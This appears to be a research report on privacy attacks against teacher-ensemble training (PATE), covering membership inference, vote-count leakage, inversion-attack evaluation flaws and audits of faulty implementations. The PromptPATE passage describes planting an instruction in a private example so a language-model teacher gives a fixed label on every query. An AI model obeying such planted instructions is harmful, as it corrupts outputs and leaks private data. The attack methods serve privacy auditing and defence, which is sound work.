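A vote count can reveal something about the person whose record the attacker submits. Wang and colleagues trained 250 teachers on the Adult data, about 41,000 records including age, working hours and marital status, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They removed the education columns. About 1% of the people held a PhD, and the researchers expected the teachers' votes to be split on these people's records, because each teacher had trained on very few of them.

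Their attacker guessed that a person had a PhD if fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed on the income. In a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of those guesses were right.

In the real population, however, only 1 person in 100 has a PhD. If an attacker's guesses are right 75% of the time in a balanced group, a guess that someone has a PhD raises the probability from 1% to about 3%, so the attacker would be wrong about roughly 97 of every 100 people flagged. Teachers may also disagree for reasons unrelated to education, such as an income close to $50,000. The experiment still shows that vote counts contain information beyond the predicted label.

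That test gave the attacker the true vote counts. In a second test, on 20 people, the attacker had to estimate the counts from votes with noise of 40. The results were similar, but attacking each person used up a full budget of 1.9, so an owner who enforced a single budget across all queries would have stopped the attack after the first person.

The people at risk don't have to be in the training data, which is why differential privacy doesn't protect them. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that the attack still violates what users expect of a private system.

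An attacker who has only the released student can't query the teachers repeatedly, but the student's probabilities might be a weak substitute. A student trained on noisy labels learns roughly how often each label wins for a given kind of input, so an uncertain prediction suggests a divided vote. That estimate would be crude with one noisy label per public image and a few hundred images, and the researchers did not test it.

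### Measuring how much one record changes

Researchers audit what the votes reveal about the training data by running the system many times with and without a particular record and comparing the answers. If some answer appears in 60% of the runs with the record and 30% of the runs without it, then ε is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, ignoring δ. An audit gives a lower bound on the true leakage, whereas a privacy proof gives an upper bound.

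Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, audited private aggregation on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used 250 teachers with noise of 40 for the first two datasets and 200 teachers with noise of 25 for CIFAR-10. A single answer reveals so little that they needed about 100 million trials per query. They couldn't train that many sets of teachers, so they trained fewer, estimated how likely a teacher was to vote for each label with and without a given record, and simulated the votes from those estimates.

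They tested three attackers.

| Record added to the private data | Queries | Leakage from private aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary image | The same image, repeatedly | Lower than with a mislabelled image |
| A mislabelled image | The same image, repeatedly | The highest of the three |
| A mislabelled image | Ordinary test images | "Negligible" |

Chadha and colleagues plot the measured ε values but don't state them in the text, so there is no single published number for the gap between the measured and proven ε. They also convert their measurements to ε with a formula that, as they acknowledge, is strictly valid only for upper bounds.

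The third attacker is the one that matters for a released student. The student learns from one noisy answer for each of a set of ordinary images, so an attacker can't learn more about a record from the student than from those answers. The audit's result is reassuring, but it depends on the strength of the attack. The researchers tried to design planted images that would change a teacher's vote on many queries, but none did better than a simple mislabelled image. They say a stronger method might exist.

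Part of the gap exists because the usual analysis overestimates the leakage from the votes, even when it accounts for the teachers' agreement. Chadha and colleagues use the same integral as Wang and colleagues to calculate the exact probability of every label, both for the votes with the record and for the votes without it.

With noise of 40, the worst-case bound on privacy loss for one answer is ρ = 1/1,600, or 0.000625. If the vote is 150 to 100 and one teacher switches sides, the answer carries on average about 0.0003 nats of information about the switch, roughly half the bound. If the vote is 230 to 20, it carries about a millionth of a nat, about 600 times less than the bound. Teachers agree strongly on most ordinary digits, so the second case is closer to what a student receives.

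The rest of the gap comes from the attacker's weak influence over the votes. Private aggregation splits the data at random, so the attacker doesn't know which teacher will get the planted image, and one image among about 240 often fails to change that teacher's vote. This protection is weaker in CaPC, a version in which several organisations each keep their own records and train their own teacher. It is weakest in PromptPATE, where each teacher is a language model prompted with one private example. An attacker can plant an example containing an instruction to give the same label every time, which changes that teacher's vote on every query. PromptPATE leaked significantly even when the queries were ordinary. A hospital group that trains one teacher per hospital is closer to CaPC than to the MNIST experiments.

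### Students that copy a teacher without noise

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that distillation alone, without noise, gives only limited privacy. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, they ran membership inference against students that had learned to imitate a teacher trained directly on the private data. The experiments tested an idea that Papernot and colleagues had thought intuitive, that a student would be safe because it never sees a private record.

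The attack can succeed even if the student never sees the teacher's training records. Suppose the private data contains an untidy seven labeled "1". The teacher learns that label and also gives it to a few similar sevens among the public images. The student learns the same mistake from them, and an attacker who queries the student with sevens of that shape sees the private image's effect on its answers. The attacks were strongest when the student's training data resembled the teacher's or when the attacker could plant records in the teacher's data.

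The MNIST experiments on private aggregation meet the first of those conditions, since the public and private digits come from the same source. The noisy vote protects the private seven because only one of the 250 teachers trained on it.

### Membership inference on the released student

In his 2021 thesis, Ihrig tested finished students using SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and a set of handwritten letters. He trained them with 250 teachers, the 2018 mechanism and privacy budgets from 1 to 10. They learned only from the labelled public images, without the semi-supervised training that Papernot and colleagues used. The table gives averages over three runs for two of the datasets.

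| Budget ε | SVHN labels | SVHN accuracy | Fashion-MNIST labels | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 62.4% | 144 | 73.7% |
| 2 | 573 | 81.3% | 506 | 80.1% |
| 3 | 1,309 | 85.1% | 1,020 | 81.8% |
| 5 | 3,206 | 87.6% | 2,557 | 82.9% |
| 10 | 7,248 | 89.4% | 4,212 | 82.8% |
| No privacy | – | 91.9% | – | 92.0% |

In the row for ε = 10, the public images ran out before the privacy budget was used up, so the students' actual ε was 8.1 for SVHN and 6.7 for Fashion-MNIST.

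He ran two membership attacks. One classifies an image as part of the private data if the student's highest probability for it exceeds a threshold. The other uses a small network trained to tell members from non-members by the student's outputs. He scored both by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

On Fashion-MNIST, the attacks did about as well as guessing at every budget. On the letters, they failed against both the private students and an ordinary classifier with no privacy protection, so that result isn't evidence about private aggregation. On SVHN, the attacks did worse against the private students than against the ordinary classifier at every budget. The threshold attack improved slightly as the budget grew, while the network attack did better at budgets of 1 and 2 than at larger ones.

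That last result is the opposite of what we would expect, because a student trained on 148 labels can't contain more information about the private images than one trained on 7,248. Ihrig suggests that a student with few labels overfits by memorising them, but those labels belong to public images, so memorising them shouldn't help anyone tell a private image from a test image. The result could also come from the SVHN design. The private data included a large extra set of images, while the non-members all came from the test set. A network could learn to tell the two collections apart and score above 0.5 without detecting membership.

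The noise also limits this score. Any membership attack on a student with total privacy loss ρ has an AUC of at most Φ(√ρ). The 2018 MNIST student had ρ = 0.193, so no attack could exceed an AUC of about 0.67, even if the attacker knew every other private image.

Five years later, Wahdany and colleagues attacked their own students, which consist of invented table rows with noisy labels. They used LiRA, a membership attack that compares a model's output on a record with the outputs of reference models trained with and without that record. Against a model with no privacy protection, LiRA had an AUC of about 0.76. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 10.9% of the members, compared with 1% for guessing. Against the private students, it performed close to guessing at both ε = 1 and ε = 10.

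They found similar protection for students from PromptPATE, the method that leaked most in the audit. The results are compatible because every attacker in the audit either planted a record or repeatedly sent the same query to the live system, and LiRA does neither. At ε = 10, the guarantee alone would allow a far more successful attack than the one they observed.

### Facts about the whole dataset

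In his other experiments, Ihrig tested whether the student reveals a property shared by many private records. He stretched the contrast of half the private images of one digit, either 0 or 1, and tested whether an attacker could detect this change from the student. The attacker does not need access to the owner's teachers.

1. The attacker trains two sets of teachers, one on data with the altered images and one on data without them.
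2. The attacker runs the public images that the owner had labelled through the student and through both sets.
3. The attacker measures the average KL divergence between the student's probabilities and those of each set, and picks the closer one.

When the attacker built the two sets from the private data, it guessed correctly for 19 of 20 students. This version is only a check that the information is there, since an attacker who already has the private data doesn't need to infer anything about it. When the attacker used only public data, it guessed correctly for 14 of 20. Coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

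Both results are weaker than they appear from the counts. Ihrig compared each student with only one pair of ensembles, and he warns that the number of runs was low. If students with different budgets shared teachers, the 20 results would amount to fewer than 20 independent tests. His public-data attacker, however, used only 16 models in each set instead of 250, so an attacker with more models might do better.

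The attacker also has to know which public images the owner labelled. Ihrig found that membership inference could help identify them, particularly at small budgets, when the student overfits to its few labels. The images are public, so identifying them breaches nobody's privacy, but it makes the next attack easier.

In one smaller test, the attack had to choose whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the images were altered, and it correctly chose 50%. In another, he trained a large network to predict a property directly from a classifier's weights. After training on about 4,000 classifiers, it was right 61% of the time. Those classifiers imitated students but had not been trained on noisy votes, so the test provides little evidence about private aggregation.

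Contrast passes through the noisy votes, as the postal company's crossed sevens would, because all 250 teachers train on some of the altered images and change in a similar way.

### The experiment that would decide it

Nobody has published a strong membership attack on a released MNIST student. The usual version would require training thousands of complete sets of teachers. With private aggregation, though, changing one private image changes only one teacher, so a researcher can train the other 249 once and reuse them.

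For each target image, the researcher would train the remaining teacher twice with the same random seed, once with the target and once with another image in its place. Both versions would then vote on the 640 public images. If all their votes match, the two datasets produce any given student with the same probability, so no attack on the student could tell them apart. Where the votes differ, the exact calculation from Chadha and colleagues gives the amount that leaks. Each teacher trains on only 240 images, so it should be feasible to repeat this for all 60,000 private images and find those that leak the most. Mislabelled copies of public images on which the teachers' votes are nearly tied would also make good targets, since one vote matters most there.

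The second stage would attack real students. For the images with the largest leakage, the researcher would train many students with fresh noise, half with the target in the private data and half without. The attacker would get each student's weights, the public images and every private image except the target, and would decide whether the target had been included. With ρ = 0.193, the best possible attacker would be right about 62% of the time. Detecting a success rate that high would take a few hundred students, while detecting a rate of 51% would take about 10,000. A rate clearly above 62% would mean an error in the proof or the code.

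Two comparisons would show which part of the method protects the record. One student would learn from the same 250 teachers without noise, and another from a single teacher trained on all the private images. Jagielski and colleagues' results suggest that the second student would leak. If the first didn't leak, most of the protection on MNIST would come from splitting the data, and the noise would matter mainly for the formal guarantee.

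Shared facts need a separate test, with sets of teachers trained from scratch. Half of the sets would be trained on data in which 40% of the sevens have a crossbar, and the other half on data in which 60% do. The attacker would have only the student and public images. The test would need at least a few dozen sets on each side, because students that share teachers don't count as independent trials.

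## Whether the published tests show what they claim

Most of the measures that researchers use to judge inversion attacks would give a good score to an attacker who learned nothing about the private images. For example, someone could submit public test digits as the result of an attack on an MNIST student model trained by private aggregation, without ever opening the model file.

### How the measures score an attacker who does nothing

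| Measure | What it compares | Score for handing in public digits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by eye | The image and a person's idea of the digit | Clear digits |
| A second classifier's verdict | The classifier's label and the intended label | Right about 99% of the time |
| Distance to the nearest training image | The image and its closest match in the private data | An error of about 0.023 per pixel |
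| Inception score | The clarity and variety of a set of images | Close to 10, the maximum |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | The recovered set and the private set as wholes | Close to 0, the best possible |
| Pixel error against one private image, chosen in advance | The image and that target | Poor, roughly as bad as a blank image |

The 0.023 is Balle and colleagues' figure for how far a typical MNIST image is from the closest one their attacker already held. FID runs both sets of images through a network trained on photographs and compares the mean ν and the covariance Σ of the network's internal features:

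FID = ‖ν₁ − ν₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ ).

The public and private digits come from the same source, so their means and covariances are nearly equal. The Inception score, which Liu and colleagues used on their private students, does not use the private images.

The trick is visible only in the last row. Pixel error can also rate a blank image as better than an accurate reconstruction that is slightly shifted. If a "1" is a solid bar two pixels wide and 20 tall, an attacker who recovers its shape exactly but places it two pixels too far to the right gets 80 of 784 pixels wrong, an error of 0.102. A blank image gets only 40 wrong, an error of 0.051.

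Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images window by window, on brightness, contrast and how well the patterns line up, and equals 1 for identical images. On MNIST, every window that is blank in both images counts as a perfect match. SSIM can also be high for images that show nothing. In *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DeepDream had the best SSIM of the attacks tested against a network trained on 20,000 small photographs. DeepDream searches pixels much as MI-Face does but penalises noisy images. Its 20,000 outputs also had the lowest pixel error, but their nearest matches were only about 140 of the training photographs, probably plain ones that any smooth blur would resemble.

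Human judges are not a reliable standard either. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed each of 300 recovered faces to four people and asked whether it matched the target. The judges split two against two on 85 of the faces.

### A second classifier as judge

Most studies since Zhang and colleagues' generative attack have measured success with a second classifier, trained on the same private images and for the same task as the target network. An attack counts as successful if this classifier gives the recovered image the intended label. Many of the face results in earlier sections were measured this way, including the drop from 73% to 44% under DP-SGD.

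Adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another that learned the same task from similar data. An image that fools the target network may therefore fool the evaluation network too, which makes the test less reliable. To check for this, Ho and colleagues ran the evaluation network on recovered faces that did not show the right person. As a control, they ran it on ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the private data.

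| Attack and private data | Judge | Wrong faces from the attack that the judge accepted | Strangers' photographs that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
| PLGMI, CelebA | FaceNet | 97.6% | 0.0% |

They then rescored 27 published set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that compared each recovered face with four real photographs of the target. The success rate for one common set-up fell from 91% to 28%, and none of the 27 reached 80% under Gemini. In a PLGMI attack on CelebA, the judge accepted 98.5% of the faces that Gemini matched to the target and 99.5% of those that it did not, so acceptance by the judge was almost no evidence of a match. When the attacker's generator was trained on paintings and other artworks, the success rate was 72.5% under the judge and 1.6% under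 Gemini.

Gemini makes mistakes too. In two checks against human opinion, it accepted 15% and 23% of the recovered images that people had rejected. With people as the reference, the usual judge wrongly accepted 44% of images, far below the 70% to 99% that Ho and colleagues found for most set-ups with Gemini as the reference. The usual judge does overstate attack success, but the size of the error is uncertain and is smaller in some settings. For an attack that saw only labels, measured success was 81% with the usual judge and 73% with Gemini.

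The judge can also rank defences wrongly. The next table gives success rates for the same attack on one face network with four defences.

| Defence | Second classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 28.7% |
| Removing some skip connections (RoLSS) | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, trained in two stages (TTS) | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| Training only the later layers on private data (TL) | 34.2% | 25.1% |
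| Negative label smoothing (LS) | 16.6% | 10.5% |

Training only the later layers cut the attack's success by more than half when measured by the second classifier, but made little difference when measured by Gemini. Ho and colleagues suggest that such defences make adversarial patterns less likely to transfer to the second classifier, which lowers the score even if the attacker recovers nearly as many real faces. DP-SGD could lower a score in the same way.

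They did not rescore any digit attacks, but the effect also occurs with images other than faces. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, attack success was 66% according to the judge and 45% according to Gemini. Wen and colleagues also used MI-Face to make images that look like random noise, and a second classifier assigned them to the intended classes with confidence above 0.9. Some of the 80% that Zhang and colleagues reported on digits could therefore come from patterns that no person would read as a digit.

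### A benchmark of ten attacks

Wen and colleagues tried to define reconstruction before comparing attacks. Under their definition, an attack must return as many images as the training set contains. The attacker may generate more and choose among them, but may not use the private images to choose. Without that rule, an attacker could generate every possible image and keep the ones that match.

They score the result with FID, coverage, and the average distance from each returned image to its nearest training image. Coverage is the share of training images that are the nearest match for at least one returned image, so an attack that keeps returning the same picture scores low on it.

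The MNIST classifiers learned the digits 0 to 4, and attackers who needed other images had the digits 5 to 9. These results are for some of the attacks on one network, trained on 20,000 images.

| Attack | Pixel error to nearest training image | Coverage by pixel error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-Face | 0.214 | 14% | 351 |
| Yang and colleagues' inversion network | 0.252 | 0.07% | 325 |
| Zhang and colleagues' generative attack | 0.098 | 24% | 97 |
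| DeepInversion, which uses statistics stored in the network | 0.087 | 21% | 65 |
| PLGMI, a later generative attack | 0.062 | 15% | 83 |

None of the ten attacks recovered a training set exactly on any dataset. Even PLGMI's digits were nearly three times as far from the private images as a fresh real digit typically is, going by the 0.023 above. (The comparison is rough, since the two studies used training sets of different sizes.)

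The benchmark also measured memorisation, meaning how much a network's chance of classifying a training image correctly falls when that image is left out of training. For this MNIST network, memorisation fell from 0.078 with 100 training images to 0.000 with 5,000 or more. Over the same range, DeepInversion's FID improved from 180 to 65. Since the attack improved as memorisation disappeared, it must have been recovering what the digits have in common.

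Faces showed the opposite trend when reconstructions were compared with particular photographs. Wen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 people, with one to 20 photographs of each. They used GPT-4o to pick which of six reconstructions, one from each size of training set, looked most like a given private photograph. For the PLGMI attack, it picked the one from the smallest set 28% of the time and the one from the largest set 8% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. FID ranked the reconstructions from the largest set above those from the smallest. When there is only one photograph per person, each class contains a single record, so an attack on the class recovers something of that record.

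### Whether an attacker could recognise a true reconstruction

A researcher can check a recovered image against the private data, but an attacker can't. This matters most for an attack that Haim and colleagues published in 2022, which recovers particular training images from some ordinary networks, with no privacy protection, using only their weights. It relies on where training ends. If a two-class network of a suitable kind fits its training data and training continues for long enough, its weights θ approach, apart from their overall scale, a sum over the training images:

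θ = Σ λ_i · y_i · ∇_θ Φ(θ; x_i).

Here Φ is the network's output, y_i is the class label, +1 or −1, and λ_i is positive only for images closest to the boundary between the classes. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and values of λ that make the two sides equal.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that many false training sets satisfy this equation as well as the true one does. In a network with one hidden layer, two images of the same class that switch on the same hidden units affect the sum only through λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂. The attacker can therefore replace them with one image,

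(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂),

and the equation still holds. Applied to handwriting, this could be a blend of two people's sevens, and nothing in the weights would show that nobody wrote it.

The equation can also hold when one image is replaced by two, on opposite sides of the original. Both must turn on the same hidden units as the original, which usually limits how far apart they can be. But there is no limit along a direction that the training images don't use. MNIST has several such directions, because some pixels near the edge are blank in every training image. A network that satisfies the equation has no weight on those pixels, so ink there doesn't affect its hidden units.

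An attacker could reject these particular fakes, because each pair would include an image with a negative amount of ink at the edge, and pixel values can't be negative. The blended seven would pass that check. So the attack depends heavily on the attacker's prior, and the experiments support this. When Refael and colleagues weakened the attacker's knowledge of the range of the data, on both synthetic data and small photographs, the search settled on images further from the real ones. Longer training made the attack harder, although it brings the weights closer to satisfying the equation.

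On a two-class student trained by private aggregation, even a perfect run of this attack would return only public images.

Some reconstructions fail because different datasets can produce the same model, and no attack could avoid this. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives the example of a straight line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the same line, so nobody can recover the original points from it. Similarly, any two private datasets that lead to the same 286 noisy labels lead to the same MNIST student.

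### What a failed attack proves

An attack on a private model may fail because there is nothing to recover or because the attack is too weak to recover it. Researchers can tell these apart by planting something that the model certainly holds. Wen and colleagues trained a face network on normal photographs and photographs with a black square in one corner, which the network memorised. DeepInversion and Zhang and colleagues' generative attack recovered the square clearly. Yang and colleagues' inversion network never recovered it, even though its own training images included some with the square.

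That inversion network is one of the three attacks that Ge and colleagues ran on their MNIST student before they declared it safe. Since the network missed a large black square, its results can hardly rule out a trace of one person's handwriting.

Wen and colleagues also attacked face networks trained with differential privacy, and the effect of the privacy training varied by attack. With the largest training set, FID worsened from 85 to 120 for PLGMI and from 93 to 98 for Zhang and colleagues' attack, but improved from 98 to 94 for KEDMI, a third generative attack. Wen and colleagues don't list ε or the networks' accuracy beside these scores, so readers can't tell whether privacy or a worse network caused the changes.

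A strong attack that fails is better evidence of privacy than a weak one that fails, but it applies only to that attack and the records it targeted. It doesn't show that the stated ε is correct, which requires checking the proof and the code.

### Nineteen violations in six programs

PATE-GAN, a relative of the method in this report, trains a data generator instead of a classifier. Its teachers vote on whether generated records look real, a student learns from those votes, and the generator learns from the student. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six public implementations, three of them by members of the team that invented PATE-GAN, and found that all six leaked more information than their stated privacy budgets allowed.

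| Fault | Implementations affected |
|---|---|
| No teachers at all: a single network sees all the private data | 2 |
| Teachers don't get separate parts of the data | 4 |
| Errors in the running total of the privacy loss | 3 |
| The program reads facts such as column ranges directly from the private data | 4 |
| Wrong type or amount of noise | 3 |
| Wrong scale for δ | 2 |
| The generator receives the exact label counts of the private data | 1 |

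The researchers found the faults partly by running the programs on the records of 858 patients, with five teachers, and logging which records each teacher saw during training. Only two programs split the data correctly. In one of the others, an indexing error gave every teacher the last teacher's records. In another, every teacher eventually saw all the records.

After 1,000 rounds, one program calculated a total privacy loss of about 30,000, another 50,000 and two others 320,000. Comparing these totals revealed an indexing error that made the lowest too small and a missing logarithm that made the highest too large. One program also got δ wrong because it used ^, which is bitwise XOR in Python, instead of **, which raises a number to a power.

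The other method was an audit, which needs no knowledge of the code. For each program, Ganev and colleagues picked a target patient and trained 1,000 generators with that patient's record and 1,000 without it, all at a stated ε of 1. The attacker saw only the generated records. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from summaries such as the mean and maximum of each column, and the researchers tested it on 400 generators from each group. They converted its errors into a lower limit on the true ε:

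ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − α − δ)/β), ln((1 − β − δ)/α), 0 }.

Here α is the false positive rate and β the false negative rate, each replaced by the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. An attacker who is wrong about 40 of the 400 in each group would show that ε is at least 1.9, which refutes a stated ε of 1. An attacker who is never wrong could only show that ε is at least about 4.7, because making no errors in 400 trials doesn't prove that the error rate is zero.

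Every program came out well above 1, both on the patient data and on a tiny dataset built to make leakage easy to see, including the two that split the data correctly and overstated their privacy loss. Ganev and colleagues suggest that PATE-GAN's own privacy analysis may be the cause, since it differs from Papernot and colleagues' in several places. For instance, it drops a condition from one of their theorems and reports an ε that depends on the private data without adding noise to that value.

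An inversion attack would probably have missed all of these faults, because a typical seven looks the same whether each teacher saw its own images or all of them. A faulty program can even be more accurate. On MNIST, the two programs without teachers produced the most useful digits. Two of the six programs belong to software libraries that are each downloaded more than 4,500 times a month. The researchers reported the faults in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them.

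### A test for a privately aggregated MNIST student

A researcher would run the same attacks, with the same settings and generator, on four models to find out where a convincing digit came from.

| Model | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 240 private images, including the target record, with no noise |
| True-label student | The public images, with their correct labels |
| Private student | The same public images, with the teachers' noisy labels |
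| Left-out student | As for the private student, except that one teacher trained on another image in place of the target |

Attacking the teacher tests whether the attack works, because the teacher trained on the target without protection. An attack that can't get more about the target from this teacher than from its replacement is too weak to test the private student.

The true-label student has no connection to the private images, so whatever an attack recovers from it came from the public images or the generator. If the attack does better on the private student, the extra information came through the votes, but it may be a pattern that many private records share, such as how people cross their sevens.

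Comparing the private student with the left-out student isolates the target record. This is the only one of the comparisons that ε limits.

The models being compared must have similar accuracy, since better classifiers are usually easier to invert. A student trained on true labels would otherwise be more accurate than one trained on the noisy vote, which makes mistakes. The researcher can give the true-label student the same number of labels and make the same share of them wrong. A single teacher is only about 84% accurate, so it should be compared with a student trained on few enough labels to score about the same.

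A line-up would measure the recovery of a record better than any measure in the first table. The researcher puts the target among nine other real images of the same digit, none of them used in training, and counts how often the attack's output is closer to the target than to the others. If the output is just a generic seven, this should happen about one time in ten. It will happen more often if the target looks typical, but that will also be true for the left-out student, so comparing the two students removes the effect.

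The budget should vary as well. The table assumes noise of 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and leaves out the threshold checks.

| Labels released | Worst-case ε | Best possible rate of telling the private student from the left-out one | Best possible success in a line-up of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 57% | 18% |
| 286 | 3.0 | 62% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 71% | 44% |
| 9,000 | 22 | 95% | 98% |

At 9,000 labels the privacy guarantee is weak enough that a good attack on a vulnerable record might succeed. The attack is probably detecting real leakage if its success grows with the number of labels, but probably measuring something else if its success stays flat or falls, as it did for one of Ihrig's membership attacks.

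The choice of target matters most. A network trained on thousands of digits barely depends on any ordinary one, as the memorisation scores showed, so almost any method would pass a test on ordinary digits. Ganev and colleagues took the 64 records furthest from the rest, ran 100 quick attacks on each and kept the most exposed one. The same procedure would suit MNIST, with some mislabelled digits added to the candidates. The final results must come from fresh runs, because the record that looked most exposed in the quick attacks may have scored highly partly by luck.

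Each result should be reported with a confidence interval. Ihrig's attacker was right about 14 of 20 students, which gives a 95% interval of 46% to 88% for the true success rate. With line-ups of ten, an attacker who guesses is right 10% of the time. About 100 students of each kind would usually be enough to detect a success rate of 25%, but detecting 12% would take nearly 4,000 of each kind.

Comparing the teachers' raw votes for the private student with their raw votes for the left-out student also tests the stated ε without an attack. If more than one teacher's vote differs on any query, the program did not keep the teachers' data separate, and the stated ε is wrong even if every attack fails.
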